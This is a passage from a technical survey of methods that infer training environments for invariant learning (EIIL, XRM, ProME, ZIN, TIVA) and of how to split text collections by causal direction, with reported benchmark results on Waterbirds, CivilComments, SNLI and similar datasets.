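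### Splitting on a reference model's mistakes

EIIL has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and search for the two environments across which it violates invariance the most.
3. Train a new predictor on those environments with IRM or group DRO.

The second step runs IRMv1 backwards. IRMv1 keeps the environments fixed and changes the predictor to make the penalty small, while EIIL keeps the predictor fixed and changes the environments to make the penalty large. If Φ̃ is the reference model and qᵢ(e) is the share of example i that belongs to environment e, the search is

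$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\|$$

Raising w slightly makes the model more confident. With the usual loss for binary labels, this lowers the loss on every example the model classifies correctly and raises it on every example it misclassifies. These effects offset each other when both kinds of example share an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment holds all the correct predictions and the other all the mistakes. In effect, EIIL splits the training data by whether the reference model was right. If that model uses only the background of a bird photograph, it misclassifies water birds on land and land birds on water. The background then always predicts the correct label in one environment and the wrong label in the other.

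For large data sets, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* replaces the search with a faster rule, which groups examples by the reference model's confidence and separates the two labels within each group. The rule doesn't determine which half of a group goes into which environment, and sending all positive examples to the same environment would reproduce the invalid split on the label. In the experiment on CivilComments, a data set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the rule separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions.

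The researchers used group DRO for the last step on both Waterbirds and CivilComments. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, in percent:

| Data set | ERM | EIIL | Group DRO with the true groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

Average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CivilComments. EIIL's gain over ERM was larger on census records that the researchers altered so that sex and race predicted income one way in training and the opposite way in the test. On that test, ERM scored 31.1% and EIIL scored 78.8%.

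### When the reference model uses the right feature

EIIL assumes that the reference model relies on the shortcut. The researchers tested this on Colored MNIST by varying the share of flipped labels. Colour is right for 85% of the pooled training images whatever that share is, but shape becomes more reliable as fewer labels are flipped. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the true environments. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned the shape and did well, while EIIL failed. The reference model misclassified mostly images with flipped labels, and splitting on these mistakes made shape look unstable. With a hand-written reference model that read only the colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

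The simulation by Lin and colleagues in which a shortcut weakens halfway through a period follows the same pattern. The first two columns give how often each feature agrees with the label in the pooled data, and the last two give accuracy in the worst test environment, all in percent:

| Shortcut | Feature to keep | ERM | EIIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 80 | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 85 | 90 | 57.3 | 16.8 |
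| 90 | 80 | 15.1 | 56.4 |
| 90 | 90 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| 95 | 80 | 7.6 | 59.4 |
| 95 | 90 | 23.4 | 53.8 |

EIIL does worse than ERM only in the second row, the one case where the shortcut is the weaker cue. So EIIL helps when ordinary training has gone wrong but otherwise does harm, and we can't tell which case applies from the training data alone.

A reference model can also fit the training data too well. On Waterbirds, a fully trained network classifies every training image correctly, which leaves no mistakes to use for splitting the data into environments. EIIL worked better there with a reference model trained for less time, probably because networks learn the background first.

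Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to make the reference model worse. They run EIIL's search, train a new ERM model on the larger of the two environments, use that model as the next reference, and repeat this about nine times. They assume that the label causes the shortcut, and that the shortcut carries more information about the label than the feature the model should use. They also conjecture that this advantage will be at least as large in the larger environment as in the full data.

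Mishra and Liu tested repeated inference on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, with one background for each digit. When about 1.5% of the training images had a different background, repeated inference clearly beat EIIL, ERM and IRM. The true environments were of little use because the share of these mismatched images was 1% in one and 2% in the other, and IRM did not beat ERM. When they raised those shares to 10% and 20%, ERM did best. Repeated inference still beat EIIL but lost to IRM, because the first reference model no longer relied mainly on the background.

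Repeating the procedure reinforces whichever cue the first model preferred. If that cue is the feature to keep, the larger environment consists of the examples where it predicts the label correctly, so the next reference model relies on it even more. Mishra and Liu also tried ordinary training with equal weight on the two inferred environments, and it matched IRM. Some of the benefit of such splits may come from giving rare examples more weight, which doesn't require any test of invariance.

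### Clustering

Instead of using a model's mistakes, one can group similar examples. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, did this for questions about images. In their data, the usual answer to "What sport…" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test, so a network that guesses from the first words of the question fails. They trained one feature extractor with a separate classifier for each environment, penalized differences between the classifiers' weights, and used the average classifier for the test. The table gives accuracy on questions that are neither yes-or-no nor about numbers:

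| Environments | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 43.33 |
| Random | 43.51 |
| Clusters of similarly worded questions | 46.35 |
| Annotated question types | 47.60 |

The clustering algorithm needed no labels, but the researchers had to decide to cluster the questions rather than the images, which they did because they knew that a question's general form should not determine its answer. Teney and colleagues attribute the improvement to the information used to make the split, and the result for random environments supports this. The split is also plausibly valid, since the annotator's answer comes after the question and cannot affect its wording.

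In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) cluster data by the relation between features and label. They argue that even recorded environments can be too coarse. For example, two sets of animal photographs might each show 90% of the cats in water and 90% of the dogs on grass, while the photographer's signature goes with cats in one set and dogs in the other. An invariance method would discard the signature but keep the background. Separating the typical 90% of each set from the other 10% would reveal that the background's relation to the label also varies.

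Their method, HRM, looks for such hidden subsets in a loop:

1. Treat all features as unstable.
2. Fit several regressions of the label on the unstable features, and assign each example to an environment according to how well each regression fits it.
3. Find the features whose relation to the label is stable across these environments.
4. Treat the remaining features as unstable and return to step 2.

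HRM assumes that the relation between the unstable features and the label differs between the hidden sources, and that the stable features help more when a predictor moves from one source to another than within a single source. In a simulation with 95% of the training data from one source, HRM's largest error over ten test environments was 0.465, compared with 0.608 for ERM and 0.472 for IRM given the true environments. A single pass through HRM's loop gave 0.577, so repeating it helped. On real data about insurance, income and house prices, HRM performed best in 16 of 18 test environments.

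In the simulation by Lin and colleagues, however, HRM scored 50%, which is chance level, in all six settings. One possible reason is that step 2 uses the label to assign examples, which can make even a true cause look unstable. HRM also selects among given columns of a table, so it cannot be applied directly to pixels. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the loop to features learned by a neural network.

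Researchers also cluster data into environments to model dynamical systems. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns each recorded trajectory to an environment, even when the number of environments is unknown. It searches for the assignment with the lowest loss, while EIIL searches for the one that is worst for its reference model.

To detect useless clusters, *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes measuring how much information each feature carries about the environment and rejecting a split if no feature reaches 0.05 nats (a unit of information). This test can reject good environments. In Colored MNIST, red and green are about equally common in both training environments, and so are the two shape classes. Neither feature by itself carries much information about the environment, even though the environments differ in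 the way IRM needs.

### Cross-risk minimization

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that most earlier methods need the labels they are meant to do without. A method that splits the data by a first model's mistakes has to stop training that model after it has learned the shortcut but before it has memorized the exceptions. On Waterbirds, earlier methods reached 79% accuracy in the worst group with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without it. Researchers found that point using a validation set with human-labelled groups. With such a set, they could instead have retrained the last layer of an ordinary network and got excellent results.

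In their comparison, removing these validation labels lowered EIIL's worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% in recognizing blond hair on CelebA. ERM, which uses no environments, scored 70.4% and 63.3% without group labels, so EIIL did worse than ERM on both datasets when neither had them.

Their own method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two "twin" networks:

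1. Assign each training example at random to one twin. Each twin trains on its own half of the data and makes predictions for the other half.
2. If a twin misclassifies an example from the other half, replace that example's label with the wrong prediction, with a probability that grows with the twin's confidence.
3. Continue training on the changed labels.
4. Among several candidate settings for the networks, choose the one with the most changed labels at the end.
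5. Put an example in the "mistake" environment if either twin gets its original label wrong, and otherwise in the other environment.

If p is the probability that the twin gives to its predicted class, and n is the number of classes, the probability of a change in step 2 is

$$\Big(p-\frac1n\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence changes the label with probability 0.8, and one made with 50% confidence never does. Each twin predicts only examples it has not trained on, so it cannot avoid mistakes by memorizing labels. When one twin mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird and the label changes, the other twin trains on the image as a land bird, and both twins rely more and more on the background. As a result, the stopping point does not need to be chosen carefully.

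With group DRO as the final step, XRM averaged 79.4% accuracy in the worst group over four standard image and text data sets, compared with 81.4% for human group labels. BAM, another method that doesn't use group labels, averaged 79.8% on the same four. Over seven data sets, XRM averaged 77.3% and human labels 70.8%, but this lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where XRM scored 69.5% and the original environments 10.2%. Human labels were about two points better over the other six.

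Pezeshki and colleagues also show where XRM fails, with four versions of the coloured digits. In each version, one feature keeps its relation to the label in the test and the other reverses it. All figures are percentages:

| Feature to keep | It is right in training | The other feature is right | ERM, test | XRM, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 75 | 85 | 37 | 71 |
| Shape | 85 | 75 | 67 | 82 |
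| Colour | 75 | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Colour | 85 | 75 | 85 | 57 |

The first and last rows have identical pooled data, as do the two middle rows. XRM does well when the feature to keep is the shape and badly when it is the colour, whichever is the stronger cue. It assumes that the shortcut is whatever the network learns fastest. For natural images this is often a better assumption than EIIL's, because XRM still works in the second row, where the shortcut is the weaker cue. But someone with only the pooled data cannot tell the second row from the third, so they cannot know whether to use XRM or ERM.

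*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (August 2026) introduces a simpler method that also avoids group labels. It blurs each training image and records whether a fully trained network's prediction changes. Based on the result, it splits each class into two groups, then retrains the network with equal weight on every group. The blur removes fine detail but leaves colours and coarse shapes, so the method assumes that the shortcut and the feature to keep differ in scale. This assumption is reasonable for birds and backgrounds, but less so when the shortcut is itself a fine detail, such as a small mark on an X-ray.

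### Environments from the model's own training

Human group labels remain common in this research. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need them. The method in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) doesn't use them for the training data but does for the validation data.

ProME drops the separate reference model and derives the environments from the network it is training. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the network's features over each class to get one "prototype" per class. It then computes a margin for every example:

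$$s(x;y)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_y\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y}\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the example's feature vector, μ_y is the prototype of its own class, and μ₁₋y is the prototype of the other class. A low margin means the example looks atypical of its class. ProME splits the data at the median margin and continues to train the same network with the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx. It saves several versions of the network during this training, fits a new last layer for each on validation data with group labels, and keeps the version with the best worst-group performance.

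This approach again assumes that ordinary training picks up the shortcut first, so that examples which contradict it get low margins. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds if the features separate into one component for the shortcut and one for the feature to keep, with little noise. In their plot of Waterbirds test pictures, 68% of low-margin pictures contradict the shortcut, compared with 1% of high-margin ones. The contrast must be much weaker in the training data, where only about 5% of pictures contradict the shortcut. Even if a split at the median put all of these in the low-margin half, they would make up only about 10% of it.

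Their comparison shows how far worst-group accuracy has risen since EIIL. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a model in the ordinary way, then fits a new last layer on group-labelled data.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| EIIL | To choose settings | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
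| DFR | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO | Throughout training | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

EIIL's 2021 scores are therefore out of date. ProME has the highest average in the comparison, 87.0%, but XRM, at 83.1%, is the better reference point for an analyst with no group labels at all. The scores for the other methods come from papers with different test procedures, so small gaps mean little.

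Most of ProME's improvement on Waterbirds does not come from its environments. Wang and colleagues varied the first stage and measured worst-group accuracy before and after fitting the new last layer:

| First stage | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split on margins | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Split on losses | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Split on margins, no invariance penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |
| Split on margins from a frozen reference model | 69.0 | 90.6 |

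The large differences in the first column almost disappear in the second, where the version without an invariance penalty does as well as the version with one. The group labels matter far more. With the same features, fitting the last layer on the validation data gave 92.5%, compared with 73.8% on the training data, which include only 56 examples of the smallest group. On CivilComments, in a shortened run, the variants ended within 0.34 points of each other, so ProME's lead of almost nine points over DFR on that dataset probably comes from something other than how it forms environments.

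ProME also bounds the worst-case loss across inferred environments. For two environments, the larger loss equals the average loss plus the square root of V-REx's penalty, so reducing both terms lowers the larger loss. The bound extends to the real groups only if each one resembles an inferred environment, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. The guarantees in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) hold even if no invariant relation exists. Such guarantees can limit a predictor's loss but cannot show that it uses the right features.

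### ZIN: searching within an auxiliary variable

ZIN restricts the search to splits based on auxiliary variables Z, such as dates or places. A small network ρ reads Z and distributes each example over K environments. Lin and colleagues train it together with the predictor:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

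R is the ordinary loss of a shared classifier ω on the features Φ, R with the subscript ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the loss in environment k, and ω_k is that environment's own classifier. The sum is the penalty from the Colored MNIST calculation. Maximizing over the split and the separate classifiers makes the penalty as large as possible, while minimizing over the features keeps it small.

Like EIIL, ZIN searches for the most damaging split, but it updates the split as the predictor changes, so it does not depend on one reference model. It also cannot sort examples freely, because two examples with the same date always go to the same environment. ZIN requires the analyst to know that Z gives valid splits (Condition 1) and exposes every shortcut (Condition 2), which replaces an assumption about shortcuts.

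In the simulation with a weakening shortcut, ZIN was given the time of each example but not when the shortcut changed. In all six settings, its accuracy in the worst test environment was within 0.7 points of that of IRM trained with the true environments. In the setting where EIIL fell to 16.8%, ZIN scored 85.4%.

The house-price experiment used homes built between 1900 and 1950 for training and homes built between 1950 and 2000 for the test. Z was the year of construction. Lin and colleagues normalized prices within each year, which also makes Z more suitable, since the year then no longer affects the average price directly. No true environments exist here, so they gave IRM and group DRO five periods of ten years each. The figures are mean squared errors:

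| Method | Average over test periods | Worst test period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM, ten-year periods | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| Group DRO, ten-year periods | 0.689 | 1.005 |
| EIIL | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | 0.334 | 0.482 |

IRM and ZIN both used the year, but dividing it into ten-year periods helped IRM little on average and not at all in the worst period. Evidently, even a suitable variable can be divided at the wrong points. Giving EIIL the year as additional information made its results slightly worse, and HRM improved on average but not in the worst period.

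On CelebA, ZIN's worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% to 67.3% as it received more annotations, while EIIL reached 50.5% without any. Group DRO reached only 58.1% even with environments based on the shortcut, so a good split does not help every method equally.

### Can the inputs supply their own auxiliary variable?

Choosing Z takes causal knowledge. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to remove this last requirement with TIVA, a method that searches the inputs for variables independent of the label and uses them as Z.

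This argument assumes faithfulness, which rules out influences that happen to cancel, so every descendant of the label depends on it. A variable that is independent of the label therefore cannot be its descendant, which is enough to satisfy Condition 1. An analyst who does not know the causes cannot test Condition 1 directly, but can test independence from the label using the available data.

Tan and colleagues' theorem for TIVA assumes that some of the inputs are independent of the label and that these inputs change the relation between every spurious feature and the label. It also assumes faithfulness. The first assumption is about the spurious features, although Tan and colleagues write that TIVA makes no assumption about them and needs no prior knowledge.

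TIVA is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the theorem allows any causal process that fits the data, while TIVA's assumptions exclude some of them. Suppose every coloured digit came with a batch number, and the batch determined how often the colour matches the label. An account that swapped the roles of shape and colour would have to make both colour and batch causes of the label, yet the batch alone would still have to reveal nothing about the label. This requires the effects to cancel exactly, which faithfulness forbids. However, the example that Lin and colleagues used for the impossibility result also involves an exact cancellation. Both labels and both colours are equally common in each environment, so the batch would influence the colour without being correlated with it. Faithfulness then fails under both accounts, and TIVA's proof does not apply even if the batch number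 is among the inputs.

TIVA has two versions. One selects among given inputs, and the other learns new features from them, as images require. The proof covers the version that selects. A learned feature can be independent of the label and still give an invalid split. In the same example, whether shape and colour agree is independent of the label. Among 10,000 pooled examples, the two agree in 6,750, and each predicts the label correctly in 94% of those. In the remaining examples, shape is correct in 35% and colour in 65%. An invariance method that used this split would discard both shape and colour.

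The selection version also has a practical weakness. It trains a predictor that uses as few inputs as possible, then treats the unused inputs as independent of the label. But the predictor may also leave out an input because it duplicates another, and such an input can depend strongly on the label.

TIVA's results are mixed. On CelebA, its worst-case accuracy was 60.3% with learned features but 45.7% with selection, below ERM's 47.6%. In the simulation, selection came close to ZIN in several settings but scored 34.8% in the hardest one, where ZIN scored 64.7%. On house prices, both versions beat ZIN, with errors of about 0.43 in the worst period. The inputs there include the year of construction, which is nearly independent of the label because the researchers normalized prices within each year. This normalization may have supplied the kind of variable that TIVA has to find.

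## Environments for text

Most text collections record where a document came from, when it appeared and sometimes who wrote it, so there are many variables to split on. But the effect of a split is harder to predict for text than for coloured digits or a table of measurements. With a table, an analyst can ask whether each column's relation to the label should hold elsewhere. Text has no such list of features, and a classifier may use vocabulary, length, punctuation, tone or some mixture that has no name. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, note that even the variables a causal graph of language would contain are unclear.

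Style and meaning also share the same words. Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto different backgrounds, but nobody can separate a sentence's style from its meaning in that way. The same word can even be positive or negative depending on the topic, as when "unpredictable" describes the plot of a thriller or the steering of a car.

Sources of text usually differ in many ways at once. The principle of sparse mechanism shift, which Eisenstein uses to explain why non-causal correlations tend to be unstable, therefore often fits them poorly. Moving from a newspaper to a web forum changes the topics, the text length, the writers' ages and the share of each label. The labeling often changes too, because sources tend to have different annotators and instructions.

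### Five ways to split a text collection

The survey *Domain Generalization* suggests encyclopedias, Twitter and news articles as environments for language models. The table compares the usual candidates.

| Split by | Shortcuts it can expose | How it can be invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genre | Length, formality, stock phrases | Words change their meaning between genres |
| Platform | Formatting, jargon, habits of one community | Platforms differ in annotators, label rules and filters |
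| Date | Names, events, slang | Label rules and word meanings change over time |
| Author group | Dialect, first names, pronouns | The same expression means different things in different groups |
| Topic | Subject words such as "pizza" and "sushi" | The topic may be an effect of the label |

Date is usually the safest variable for splitting text into environments, since a label can rarely affect when someone wrote the text. It is often not very informative, though, because a habit such as marking contradictions with "not" probably changes little from year to year. Platforms differ more, so they can expose more shortcuts, but they also carry the greatest risk of inconsistent labels. One remedy is to have one team of annotators relabel a sample from every platform.

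Author groups are the natural choice of environment when the concern is dialect, but using them can make a model discard useful information. A word that is an insult from a stranger may be friendly within a group, so its relation to toxicity differs between groups because its meaning does. Genre environments have the same problem with words like "unpredictable", whose sentiment depends on what is being described. Reading words in context helps in both cases. For example, a model that does so can keep "unpredictable plot" as a sign of praise, while a model that counts single words can only keep or drop "unpredictable".

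Topic needs the most care because analysts often compute it from the text. Suppose half of all product reviews are unfavourable, and 40% of the unfavourable reviews and 5% of the favourable ones discuss refunds. The "refund" environment is then 89% unfavourable and the other is 39% unfavourable. People write about refunds because they are unhappy, so splitting on this topic partly splits on the label, and nearly every word will look unstable across the two environments.

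### Causal direction: review helpfulness and film genre

Whether the label is a cause or an effect of the text matters for the choice of method as well as for the split. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a simple test: change something irrelevant in a text and see whether the prediction changes. Let Z be the information that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have read if Z had been z. A *counterfactually invariant* predictor f gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

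$$f(X(z_1)) = f(X(z_2))\quad\text{for every pair of values } z_1, z_2$$

This definition does not require a list of features. It assumes only that the text has a part that Z does not influence, and a counterfactually invariant predictor uses only that part.

Veitch and colleagues give one example for each causal direction. In the causal example, Y is the number of "helpful" votes for a product review, and Z is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. In the anti-causal example, Y is a reviewer's star rating of a film, and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the text. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances, should not change the predicted rating.

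Nobody can observe the same review with a different Z, but the causal graph implies independence conditions that one can test on ordinary data. Every counterfactually invariant predictor meets the condition for its graph:

| Causal structure | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The text causes the label, and a common cause, but no selection, links Y and Z | f(X) is independent of Z |
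| The text causes the label, and selection, but no common cause, links Y and Z | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

The last row also requires the link between Y and Z to be *purely spurious*, meaning that once Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y.

A wrong guess about the causal structure can force a predictor to make errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that romances and horror films are equally common, and that 80% of romances and 40% of horror films get good ratings. A predictor that is always right predicts "good" in those proportions, which satisfies the condition for anti-causal tasks but not plain independence from genre. If an analyst enforces plain independence, the predictor must predict "good" at the same rate for both genres, so it will be wrong on at least 20% of the reviews.

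For helpfulness, suppose half of the reviews are detailed, regardless of sentiment. Because book buyers write positive reviews and also vote generously, the shares of helpful reviews are as follows:

| | Positive review | Negative review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Not detailed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A predictor that looks only at detail predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But among the reviews that really were helpful, 69% of the positive ones and 86% of the negative ones are detailed, so the condition "given Y" fails. A penalty based on that condition would count against this good predictor, and one way to reduce the penalty would be to use sentiment.

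Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and tested both penalties with BERT. In one anti-causal experiment with Amazon reviews, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an artificial variable Z that was correlated with the rating. Switching Z changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and in at least 2.8% with the unconditional one, which also reduced accuracy when it was strong. In another anti-causal task, recognizing whether a review was about clothing, the unconditional penalty, which is the wrong one for anti-causal data, made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did. On natural language inference, the conditional penalty clearly improved accuracy in the worst group, while the unconditional one did not improve on ordinary training.

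Passing the test does not prove counterfactual invariance, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The penalties are also too strict if the relevant part of the text is correlated with Z for some other reason.

The film genre Z is not an environment because all its values occur within one data set, but the same conflict arises if a website E replaces it. CORAL and similar methods require the features Φ(X) to be independent of E, whereas IRM with a yes-or-no label requires Y to be independent of E given Φ(X). In an anti-causal task, the distribution of the right features given Y is the same in every environment. If every environment also has the same share of each label, both independence conditions hold for these features, so both kinds of method can select them. The conditions conflict when the shares differ, as in the example with romances and horror films.

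Whether a label is a cause or an effect of the text depends on who produced it and when. In sentiment classification, for example, a star rating from the reviewer is a cause of the text, but a rating from annotators who read the review later is an effect of it.

### Natural language inference, from artificial to natural shortcuts

In natural language inference, annotators typically receive a sentence and a label and write a second sentence to fit, so the task is anti-causal. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tests IRM on this task in increasingly realistic settings. The steps from artificial to natural data are still instructive, although the models are now old.

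The first experiment was a text version of Colored MNIST, with "sentences" one or two characters long. The true rule was right for 75% of the training labels, while an added character agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the added character was reversed in the test, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

Dranker and colleagues then turned to SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 real sentence pairs, and put an artificial token in front of each second sentence. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They trained all of BERT's weights. The figures are accuracies in percent:

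| Training | Token right in 80% of test examples | In 33% | In 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data without tokens | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

When the token was always wrong, IRM recovered less than half of the loss. ERM also did much better than in the toy experiment, leaving less for IRM to correct, because BERT can get about 90% of the answers right from the sentences alone, while the token is right only 80% of the time on average.

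The final experiments used two natural shortcuts: certain words in the second sentence that predict the label, and a large overlap in words between the two sentences, which suggests that the second follows from the first. Experimenters cannot add or remove such features directly, so Dranker and colleagues trained an auxiliary model on the shortcut alone, for example on only the second sentence. They set aside the examples where the model had low confidence and sorted the rest by whether its prediction was right. They then made two environments by mixing the two groups in ratios of 70 to 30 and 90 to 10. The procedure resembles EIIL, except that this reference model has little access to the right features.

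| Shortcut and method | No shortcut | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second sentence, ERM | 84.5 | 97.4 | 62.6 |
| Second sentence, IRM | 82.6 | 91.4 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap, ERM | 85.2 | 96.7 | 62.7 |
| Word overlap, IRM | 83.8 | 95.4 | 64.1 |

The first two rows are accuracies in percent, and the last two are F1 scores averaged with equal weight for each class. IRM gains 2.5 and 1.5 points where the shortcut is wrong, but the standard deviations across repeated IRM runs were 2.3 and 3.9 points, so the first gain is barely larger than the noise and the second is smaller. On HANS, a separate set of sentence pairs designed to defeat the overlap shortcut, IRM did slightly worse than ERM. Both methods got fewer than 6% of the pairs right when the second sentence did not follow from the first.

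The split itself may be part of the problem. Five people labelled each SNLI test example, and only three of them agreed on 31% of the examples where the shortcut was wrong, compared with 11% where it was right. If the training data are similar, the environment with more exceptions also has less reliable labels, so the relation between meaning and label differs slightly between environments. This is a mild form of the invalid split Lin and colleagues warn against, which is based on input and label together.

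Dranker and colleagues also found that IRM performed best relative to ERM when the shortcut was strong and common and the training set was large. On smaller training sets, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy even on the training data.

The pairs in the overlap experiment come from MNLI, which covers several genres that could serve as environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) cites Dranker and colleagues as having tried this with limited benefit, but the environments in their 2021 experiments were all designed to differ in the strength of a known shortcut. Splitting by genre may not help much here, because the shortcuts come from how annotators write the second sentence, and they probably worked in much the same way whatever the genre of the first. Splitting by annotator would be more likely to expose their habits.

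### Three kinds of shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues got much better results from IRM. They asked whether its success depends on how a shortcut arises, and created three kinds:

- For a label-generated shortcut, they inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test.
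- For confounding, a hidden variable altered some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misrepresented the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test.
- For selection, they inserted nothing but chose which examples to include. For instance, 70% or 90% of the book reviews in a training environment were either positive and helpful or negative and unhelpful. The test contained only the exceptions.

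They applied each to three data sets: helpfulness of Amazon book reviews, the topic of AG News articles (four classes), and whether a film description from IMDB belongs to a thriller or a romance. For the last two, the selected shortcut was the length of the text. The table shows accuracies in percent:

| Shortcut | Data set | ERM, in distribution | IRM, in distribution | ERM, test | IRM, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
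| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
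| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM did better on the reversed test in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, regardless of the kind of shortcut or the causal direction. It did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. For the anti-causal task, its advantage on the reversed test depends on the equal class shares that Grunenwald and colleagues imposed, and they state that IRM may fail without them.

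Their assignment of causal directions shows how debatable such judgments are. They treat a film's genre as a cause of its description, but a news article's topic as an effect of the article. The text comes first if an editor files finished articles under headings, but the topic comes first if an editor commissions a sports story.

The results for confounding are less secure than the table suggests. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by comparing four values at four rates of flipped labels, averaging over several strengths of the shortcut. In the confounding runs of this search, ERM beat IRM on the out-of-distribution data for every data set, every rate of flipped labels and every λ, although they write that IRM consistently did better. They also chose λ by its out-of-distribution accuracy, which an analyst without test data can't do.

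The size of the gains also depends on the 20% of training labels that they flipped to make the label-generated shortcut more attractive. In the search on AG News with this shortcut, ERM scored 80.7% with no flipped labels and 30.9% with 25% flipped. IRM, at the λ they finally chose, scored worse than ERM with no flipped labels, at 73.3%, but reached 80.5% with 25% flipped. On Amazon reviews, IRM beat ERM even with no flipped labels, by 67.6% to 41.2%.

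Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the gap between the environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut constant. With an average of 85%, for example, a gap of 20 points means the shortcut is right 75% of the time in one environment and 95% in the other. Without a gap, IRM has no difference to detect and behaves like ERM. IRM often started to discard the shortcut even when the gap was small, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) had found the same tendency on variants of Colored MNIST. The effect of small gaps is encouraging, but these data sets provide 35,000 to 50,000 examples per environment before any selection, and a small gap requires more data than a large one.

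### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

The inserted word "moon" has no bearing on whether a book review is helpful. Real shortcuts are usually harder to separate from the rest of the text, so Grunenwald and colleagues added two experiments with less artificial cues.

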